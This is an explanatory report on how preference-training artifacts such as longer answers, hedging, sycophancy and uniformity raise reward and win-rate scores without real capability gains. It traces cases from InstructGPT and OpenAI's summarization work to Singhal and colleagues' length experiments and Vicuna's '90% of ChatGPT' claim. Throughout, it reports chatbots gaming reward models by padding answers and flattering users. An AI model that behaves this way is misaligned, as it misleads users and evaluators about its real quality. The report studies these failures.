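# How reward-model artifacts get mistaken for capability gains in public accounts

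## How preference scores work and what they leave out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini begin as language models, programs that predict the next word of a text. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the model on an enormous body of writing. It learns grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning, but it doesn't yet reliably answer questions. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. Much of this stage uses preferences between answers. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train the chatbot to give answers like the ones picked.

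Preference training has made chatbots far more useful, but it has also made some of them wordier, more cautious, more flattering or more alike without making them more accurate. These changes can also raise preference scores, and companies, researchers and journalists have at times reported the higher scores as gains in ability. The confusion starts with how developers build the scores.

### From human choices to a reward

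*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method in the form that later work adopted. The researchers, at OpenAI, started from the company's GPT-3 model and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. They first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts, in a step called supervised fine-tuning.

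Next the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Such records are called preference data. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. In the last step, which involved no human labelling, the chatbot answered another set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

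A reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to people's choices. Nearly everyone uses one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for answers A and B. If they are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, A has about a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The difference r_A − r_B is the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

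The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so no point on the scale separates a good answer from a bad one. The reward is also a single number. In *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying his RLHF textbook, Nathan Lambert lists what this assumes away: preferences change over time, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions. If one contractor picks an answer because it is correct and another picks it because it is friendly, both choices are recorded the same way.

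People also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of people whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy and other people's choices with 70% accuracy, which is about as well as one contractor predicts another. Errors at that rate would do little harm if they were scattered, but they are worse when they follow a pattern, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns reward and can find that pattern.

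Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes this problem from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized chatbot earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the higher reward no longer means that users are getting what they wanted.

Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the chatbot's probabilities for its answers move away from those of the model it started as. They measure this distance with Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the penalty is called the "KL penalty". An answer that the starting model would almost never have given needs a much higher reward for training to favor it. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the chatbot near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and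 it preserves variety, since without it the chatbot could end up giving only a few high-reward answers.

In three experiments in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tripled the penalty for departing from the starting model, but the answers still came out longer than the starting model's.

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, DPO, needs no separate reward model. It builds on a known result about the chatbot that best balances a given reward against the KL penalty. That chatbot's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and starting probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term,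 so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can then train the chatbot directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of each winner relative to its loser.

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the preference data and any biases in it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that DPO produces the same drift towards longer responses when training runs long enough. The term "preference optimization" covers both DPO and training with a separate reward model.

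Commercial training now combines preference scores with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among others, and says their relative weights shape the finished model. A single update can therefore make a chatbot both better at mathematics and more effusive.

### Artifacts and capability gains

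A *reward-model artifact* is a change in a model's output that raises its reward or preference score without a matching gain in what developers want the score to measure. A *capability gain* is an increase in the tasks a model can do correctly, shown by a check that does not depend on how the answer sounds. For example, the check might compare a final number with the known solution or run a program against tests. These checks have limits too. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained only on final answers can reach them by guesswork.

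InstructGPT shows how loosely preference scores and ability can be connected. Contractors strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, yet the reinforcement-learning step made it worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues repaired most of the damage by mixing some ordinary next-word prediction back into the training. The contractors' preferences, the main measure of quality, showed little sign of either the loss or the repair. The model also made a real gain. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

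Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) define artifacts more formally in *RRM*. They split the causes of a preference into the quality of an answer as a response to its prompt, and features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If the longer answer wins 80% of the recorded comparisons, they note, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also prove that when quality and artifact are perfectly correlated in the data, ordinary reward-model training cannot identify which of them caused the preference. Their definition is a little too narrow for this report because it excludes agreement with a user's opinion, which depends on the prompt that stated the opinion.

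Four artifacts account for most of the public confusion. The easiest to measure is length, along with the headings and bullet points that often come with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while leaving the rest unchanged as far as possible. Reward models, language models acting as judges, and people then chose between the answers in each pair. The models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the list version 89.5% of the time. Across all the features tested, the models' choice contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For lists, though, the reward models and the people mostly agreed, so a preference for lists is not in itself evidence of a faulty reward model.

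Hedging means qualifying an answer, and abstention means declining to give one. Either can be right when the model does not know the answer. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that InstructGPT sometimes gave "long hedging answers to simple questions", where no uncertainty justified the caution. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness, a related problem, by replacing a few specific claims with many broad ones, and the reward models went against the human majority more than half the time. Lambert lists the opposite problem, answers that sound confident but help no more than plainer ones, among the products of over-optimization.

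Researchers use *sycophancy* to mean both praising the user and agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced the people with those judges would have created a strong incentive for sycophancy, even though the people were indifferent to it.

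Unlike the rest, uniformity, a narrowing of the range of wordings, structures and ideas, can't be seen in a single answer. A judge who sees one pair at a time may reasonably prefer the same tidy structure each time and never see that a thousand answers now share it. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't record the loss of variety.

### Three reasons a score can rise

When a new version of a chatbot beats the old one in head-to-head comparisons, its answers may be correct more often. They may also be no more correct but easier to use, because the main point comes first or the steps are in order. Or they may have features that judges favor whether or not those features help anyone.

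In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert compares two answers that show how hard the last two can be to separate. Both come from Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, one from before preference training and one from after. Asked to explain RLHF, the earlier model writes four paragraphs of prose. The later one gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points and bold headings. Some readers will find the second version easier to use and others will find it padded. Lambert argues that style has real value for users, a question that comes up again with the public leaderboards of 2024 and 2025. But a reader's preference for either answer doesn't show whether the model can now do more. Preference training can also improve capability, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the same stage of training improved Tülu 3's mathematics and coding.

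A preference score alone can't establish that a new model is better, because longer answers can also raise the score. Suppose a judge's log-odds of choosing the new model equal the difference in quality plus a term for length. If the two models are equally good, the quality difference is 0. If the new model's longer answers add 0.4, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a win probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.599, so it wins about 60% of comparisons.

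A press release could truthfully announce that judges prefer the new model by three to two. It might go on to call the model smarter, and a news report might repeat the word. Now give both models 1,000 questions with known answers. If each gets 700 right, the correctness test shows no gain at all. Collecting more votes would not help, since it would only pin down the 60% more exactly. Other combinations of quality and length give the same figure, or one close to it:

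| Quality difference | Length term | Total log-odds | New model's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 55% |

In the second row, the whole lead is real. In the third, the new model is worse but still wins a majority. A reader who sees only the right-hand column cannot tell these cases apart.

The example takes its form from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which estimates a length term from actual comparisons and then sets it to zero. Doing the same here would return the first row to 50%. Length and quality are harder to separate in real judgments. Longer answers may contain useful detail, as Singhal and colleagues allow, and in that case part of the 0.4 should count as quality.

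### How the scores reach the public

A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins, and it always depends on the opponent. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but the same InstructGPT model won 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use an *LLM judge* instead, a large language model (LLM) that reads two answers and picks one, or grades a single answer. The judge is cheap enough to run after every experiment, but it has its own biases, which may differ from those of the people it replaces. Tuning a chatbot to score well with the judge tends to exploit those biases.

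An *Arena score* comes from human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than three million votes. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one, on a scale like chess's Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the 60% win rate in the example would be a lead of about 70 points.

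These ratings are relative, so they don't measure whether either answer was good. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. During 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but the ranking did not reflect this. Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Complaints that a chatbot has got worse therefore need as much care as announcements that it has improved.

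These scores appear in four kinds of public account. Research papers usually define the judge and the opponent, though often far from the headline figure. Leaderboards reduce each model to a rank. A company's release notes for an update may give a win rate or only an adjective such as "more helpful". News reports mostly draw on the other three. The company that makes a model has more information than any of these accounts provide. OpenAI, for example, says it tests candidate models on mathematics and coding, has experts try them, and releases them to a small share of users to compare ratings and usage. A company does not have to include much of this in its announcement, and in 2025 OpenAI admitted that its notes on one ChatGPT update had not told users enough about what had changed.

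## 2020 to 2023: Longer answers from the first models trained on human feedback

OpenAI's researchers ran into the problem of length before they built InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF, the method later used for InstructGPT, to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They kept only posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on people's judgments. The trained models still wrote longer summaries than the posters had, because the contractors judging the summaries preferred longer ones even within that narrow range.

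### How much of the gain survived a length adjustment

Contractors compared each model's summaries with the ones the posts' authors wrote. One model, trained on human feedback, had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Contractors preferred its summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

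To find out how much of this preference depended on length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for either-or outcomes, to the contractors' choices. Its inputs were which models had written the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected win rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the feedback-trained models' win rate against the human-written summaries by about five percentage points, but the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained by imitation. The AlpacaEval leaderboard adopted a similar correction in 2024.

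Most of the improvement remained after accounting for length. When the researchers plotted preference separately at each length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model was preferred to both alternatives at every length. Contractors also rated its summaries higher for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the post's important points. The largest gain was in coverage, which is also the easiest of these qualities to improve by adding words.

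In a side experiment on news articles, adjusting for length had a much larger effect. Contractors rated an article's first three sentences 6.23 on a seven-point scale and the human-written summary 5.54, but the article's sentences were about 50% longer. The researchers' regression estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length, which removes about four-fifths of the lead.

The reward model gave more weight to length than the contractors did. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then had other people and the reward model compare the old and new versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred the new version 88.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 76.2% for people and 66.0% for the larger reward model. A model trained against those scores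 would learn to add material more readily than to cut it.

A year later, OpenAI tried to control for length while collecting the preferences. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), contractors had to pick the summary that made better use of its length, for example when comparing one of 100 tokens with one of 200. The researchers also capped the lengths. They found that length then had no significant effect on judged quality, so they didn't need to correct for it afterwards.

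### A small model preferred to a large one

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, which applied the method to instructions of all kinds. The company had trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The result that attracted most attention was that contractors preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues compared every model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the contractors' sample answers. Contractors chose the smallest InstructGPT's answers over that model's more often than they chose GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a prompt containing worked examples.

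OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), repeated the comparison and gave both models' sizes. In a Twitter post that the news site ForkLog reproduced, OpenAI wrote that the new models were "better at following human intent than a 100x larger model". The post did not mention that the comparison involved only the smallest of the three InstructGPT models. Several outlets then described InstructGPT as a whole as a small model. PC Gamer's *Human reinforced learning could mean 'more truthful and less toxic' AI* gave it 1.3 billion parameters and said it had "simply been better trained". The Decoder called it significantly smaller than GPT-3. In Fortune, Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) put it at about 1.5 billion parameters. Readers could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had surpassed its largest model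 with one about a hundredth of the size.

Ouyang and colleagues' own benchmark results show something different. These are scores on standard tests, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the sensible continuation (% correct) | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| SQuADv2: answer from a passage (F1) | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
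| DROP: count, compare or calculate from a passage (F1) | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |

On all four tests, the small InstructGPT was far behind the large GPT-3 and at most slightly ahead of the small GPT-3 it started from. HellaSwag is the fairest of the four for this comparison, because the model chooses among prewritten endings, so its own style doesn't affect the score. F1 and BLEU measure overlap with a reference answer, so a correct full-sentence answer can score lower than a correct two-word one. Worked examples, which show the expected format, raised the small InstructGPT's DROP score to 23.9. The large GPT-3 reached 35.3 with the same examples, so format doesn't explain the whole gap.

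The small model had learned to do what the prompt asked. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, told Kahn that GPT-3, if asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might write more requests of the same kind. A model that attempts the task will usually beat one that doesn't, even with much less knowledge. OpenAI said in its announcement that the training had "unlocked" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training.

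For OpenAI's customers this was a real improvement. Kahn reported that InstructGPT scored a little lower on academic tests, and concluded that such tests may be a poor guide to what businesses want. Ouyang and colleagues' figures partly support that view, because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But usefulness on those requests doesn't show that a small model can reason or translate as well as a large one. The preference result and the benchmark results are both sound, and the mistake was to read the preference result as an overall ranking of ability.

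In the announcement, OpenAI also said that it did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests. For the largest InstructGPT, this was nearly true when the prompt included worked examples. It scored 33.3 on DROP, against GPT-3's 35.3, and the two were level on SQuADv2. Without examples, it scored 15.2 on DROP, against GPT-3's 27.5. Most of this decline came before preference training, when the model learned to imitate the contractors' answers and its score fell to 15.8.

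InstructGPT's headline win rates are not adjusted for length, so it is hard to say how much length contributed to them. The instructions for the final evaluations did tell contractors to count "overly long or rambling answers" against a model. Even so, a reward model could learn to favor length from sensible choices. In one example from Ouyang and colleagues, the prompt asked what would happen if a cannonball were fired at a pumpkin at high speed. The largest InstructGPT wrote a paragraph saying that the result was hard to predict, listed factors such as the ball's density, and gave complete obliteration as one possibility. GPT-3's much shorter answer was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Anyone would be right to prefer the long answer, but in training data that choice would also count as evidence that longer answers are better.

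### When more reward means worse answers

Very long answers became a problem at OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention in a footnote to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that in other InstructGPT experiments they had seen trained models write at great length when people would have preferred short answers. Their paper measures over-optimization, the general process behind such failures.

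Measuring this with people would have taken an enormous number of judgments, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated the scores from this "gold" model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimized a chatbot against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results. Some runs used reinforcement learning, and others used best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

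In both cases the proxy's score went on rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from a larger set makes the result worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt,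 and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same curve with human judges. They trained a series of summarizers against an early reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. As the penalty weakened, contractors at first liked the summaries more, then less and less. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the contractors' choices.

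Random error in the reward model can't produce such a fall by itself. In the simplest case Gao and colleagues analyse, the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise. Picking high-scoring answers then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If they vary equally, half of each extra point of reward is a real gain in quality, so the reward overstates the improvement but quality doesn't fall.

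Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong in a consistent direction about answers unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. If the longer answer is always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the chatbot will then write answers longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length instead of information, and the chatbot can then make its answers longer without making them more informative.

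Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The KL penalty helped less than its wide use suggests. At a given distance, runs with and without the penalty reached the same gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings.

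The experiment's main limitation is that its gold standard was itself a reward model. If that model overrated long answers, the experiment would have counted padding as quality. The researchers acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse, and smaller models relied more heavily on length. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and derived a new law that also includes the amount of preference data. Their formula accounted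 for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### How much of the reward was length

By 2023 researchers outside OpenAI could run the whole procedure on open models, and the models' answers kept getting longer too. Most of these researchers attributed this to a quirk of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. In October 2023 Singhal and colleagues asked whether the training instead achieved little beyond making answers longer.

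They started from versions of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to follow instructions. They trained these with PPO on three sets of preference data:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
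- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, and the prompt for the worse one included an instruction such as to be unhelpful.

Training more than doubled the average answer length on WebGPT, from 100 tokens to 230. The average rose from 59 to 94 on RLCD and from 203 to 257 on Stack. One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory and posture. Afterwards, it wrote a long paragraph that mentioned discomfort, safety, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of "choice and comfort".

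Reward also went up on all three datasets. To see how much of the increase came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

Suppose short answers receive an average reward of 0 and long ones receive 1, both before and after training. The starting model writes 80% short answers and the trained model writes 20%. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8 only because more of the answers are long, so the non-length gain is zero. If training had also raised the average reward in each length bucket by 0.1, the total gain would be 0.7 and the non-length share would be about 14%.

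On WebGPT, the non-length gain was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, or 2%. It was 27% of the total on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's figure is higher partly because its starting answers were already close to the maximum length and could not grow much.

The 2% figure also needs some care, because trained WebGPT answers were so much longer that few of them shared a length bucket with answers from before training. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the reward gain that did not come from length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. By either estimate, most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD came from length.

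### Training on length alone

A reward gain is a score from the same model the chatbot trained against, so the researchers also used outside judges. They chose AlpacaFarm, a system of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and had it compare answers to 500 new prompts from each dataset. Ordinary PPO beat the starting model on all three. Then they threw away the learned reward model and rewarded length alone:

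reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer hits the target length L, and it falls off on either side. They set L at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Nothing in this formula depends on what the answer contains. The table gives win rates over the starting model, with average length in tokens in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
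| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a sampling error of about two points, so the first two rows are effectively the same. On this test, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than counting tokens. Someone who saw only the first row would have taken it as evidence that the reward model had learned what people value.

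The last row rules out the simplest explanation, that the judges picked whichever answer was longer. The starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the longest, with no further training. On WebGPT, these answers were longer than those from the model trained with the length-only reward, but they did slightly worse than the starting model's ordinary answers. On RLCD, they did barely better than the ordinary answers. They came close to matching the trained models only on Stack.

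So length-only training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but the penalty lowers the reward for such unusual text. Adding ordinary descriptive detail draws a smaller penalty, and judges may well like the detail. The third row fits this explanation, since without the penalty answers were longer but won less often on WebGPT and RLCD. The length-only reward may therefore have produced some real improvement in the answers. The experiment still counts against the learned reward model, because that model contributed nothing measurable beyond what a target length and a KL penalty could achieve.

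Singhal and colleagues rely more on their other measurements than on their judges, because the judges were also language models and may share the preference for length. Longer answers can also carry more information, and some of the trained model's answers were plainly better. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails and then discussed every other option. The paper doesn't measure how often training corrected an answer like this, so its results don't show how much capability gains contributed to the win rates.

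### Where the bias came from

None of four changes to PPO prevented longer answers, which suggests that PPO was not the cause. The changes were a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a direct penalty on length, and leaving overlong answers out of training. The last two often stopped the model from learning at all. The simulated judges preferred ordinary PPO to most of the versions that worked.

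WebGPT was a partial exception. Rescaling its rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and simulated judges were almost evenly split between the short and long versions. The roughly 100 extra tokens per answer had added almost nothing, even as measured by the simulated judges' preferences.

The reward models turned out to be the main source. Singhal and colleagues measured how accurately each one predicted the recorded preferences. They also measured how closely its scores followed length among eight answers to the same prompt, where a correlation of 1 would mean that reward rose in exact proportion to length. Then they balanced the data, discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length, and trained new reward models:

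| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Ordinary reward model: accuracy | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Ordinary reward model: correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| After balancing: accuracy | 52.6% | 73.1% | 61.9% |
| After balancing: correlation with length | −0.13 | 0.62 | −0.09 |

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores closely followed length. After the data was balanced by length, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance (50%), so it had learned little else. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation between score and length, even though the data no longer favored longer answers overall.

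The researchers tracked the reward model's confidence in each pair during training to find out how a mild imbalance became a strong bias. Confidence stayed near zero for most pairs, meaning that the model never learned to tell the better answer from the worse. In most of the pairs where its confidence was high, the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually favored the longer answer over the recorded choice. The model seems to have learned a preference for longer answers from a small number of easy examples and then applied it everywhere. Larger reward models, with 13 billion parameters, were only slightly more accurate.

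Balancing worked on Stack, where a chatbot trained against the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, down from the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred it to ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing gave shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but the judges preferred them only 44% of the time. Another method added training pairs in which an answer to the question asked was preferred to an answer to a different question. This weakened the link between reward and length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but the chatbots improved only on Stack. No remedy worked on every dataset, and audits of reward models in 2026 were still testing for length bias.

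The direction of the length bias depends on what the preferences are about. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to score harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores fell as answers got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the answers. A short reply, or a refusal to answer, is often harmless. But after a while, this training began to produce strange-looking answers.

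## 2023: Chatbots graded by the impression they made

By early 2023, chatbots could handle so many open-ended requests that older standard tests missed much of what users noticed. Many evaluators instead judged answers by overall impression, asking crowdworkers, professionals or GPT-4 (then OpenAI's strongest model) which answer was better.

### Vicuna and 90% of ChatGPT

On March 30, the Vicuna Team (2023), a group of students and professors from several universities, announced an open chatbot, which it said had "90%*" of ChatGPT's quality. In a note marked by the asterisk, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The team had trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, for about $300.

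GPT-4 wrote the 80 test questions and graded the answers. For each question, it read Vicuna's answer next to a rival's and gave each a mark out of ten based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna's marks totaled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

That percentage is hard to interpret because marks out of ten have no meaningful zero. Even LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, scored 513 points, or 74% of Vicuna's 694. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 694 points when comparing them with LLaMA's, but only 638 when comparing them with ChatGPT's.

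The team wrote "quality" in the title, but in the text they also credited Vicuna with 90% of the "capability" of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Further down, they warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, and that Vicuna was not good at reasoning or mathematics. MBZUAI, a partner university in Abu Dhabi, used the more careful phrase "subjective quality" in its announcement, *Collaboration releases Vicuna*, but concluded that a much smaller model need not be lower in quality. The Decoder's *Vicuna* had the most accurate headline: GPT-4 "likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT".

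In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which tested whether training a model on ChatGPT's answers closes the gap in ability with ChatGPT. They didn't test Vicuna but trained their own models in a similar way, starting from LLaMA and the older GPT-2 and taking more than half of their training examples from ShareGPT.

Seventy-one crowdworkers compared the new imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate, but most readers would still take it to mean that the models were close to ChatGPT.

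Tests with fixed answers gave a very different picture. The researchers used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, HumanEval, which runs a model's programs against tests, and Natural Questions, which asks for short facts. Training on general ChatGPT conversations improved on plain LLaMA in none of them, and adding more conversations didn't help. On Natural Questions the scores fell:

| Model | No ChatGPT data | General ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers |
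|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. As with InstructGPT's benchmark scores, some of the fall may come from format, since this test counts only exact matches. The examples behind the right-hand column had answers only a few words long, so part of that gain may also come from format. But scores did not rise on MMLU either, a multiple-choice test where format matters much less.

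The models did learn ChatGPT's style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, while the imitator trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. That was close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when it answered the same prompt a second time. GPT-4 classed 57% of plain LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of the imitator's and 98% of ChatGPT's. In one example, about two methods of reinforcement learning, the imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong.

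The crowdworkers often missed such errors, which take expertise or time to find. Gudibande and colleagues had also left coding prompts out of the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, so the human ratings did not cover coding, one of the imitators' weak areas. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' but favored ChatGPT slightly more. This counts against Vicuna's 90%, which also came from GPT-4's ratings.

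The imitators had no reward model or preference data of their own. OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT on human preferences, and the imitators picked up the resulting style by copying its answers. A preference-tuned style can therefore spread to models that nobody has tuned on preferences.

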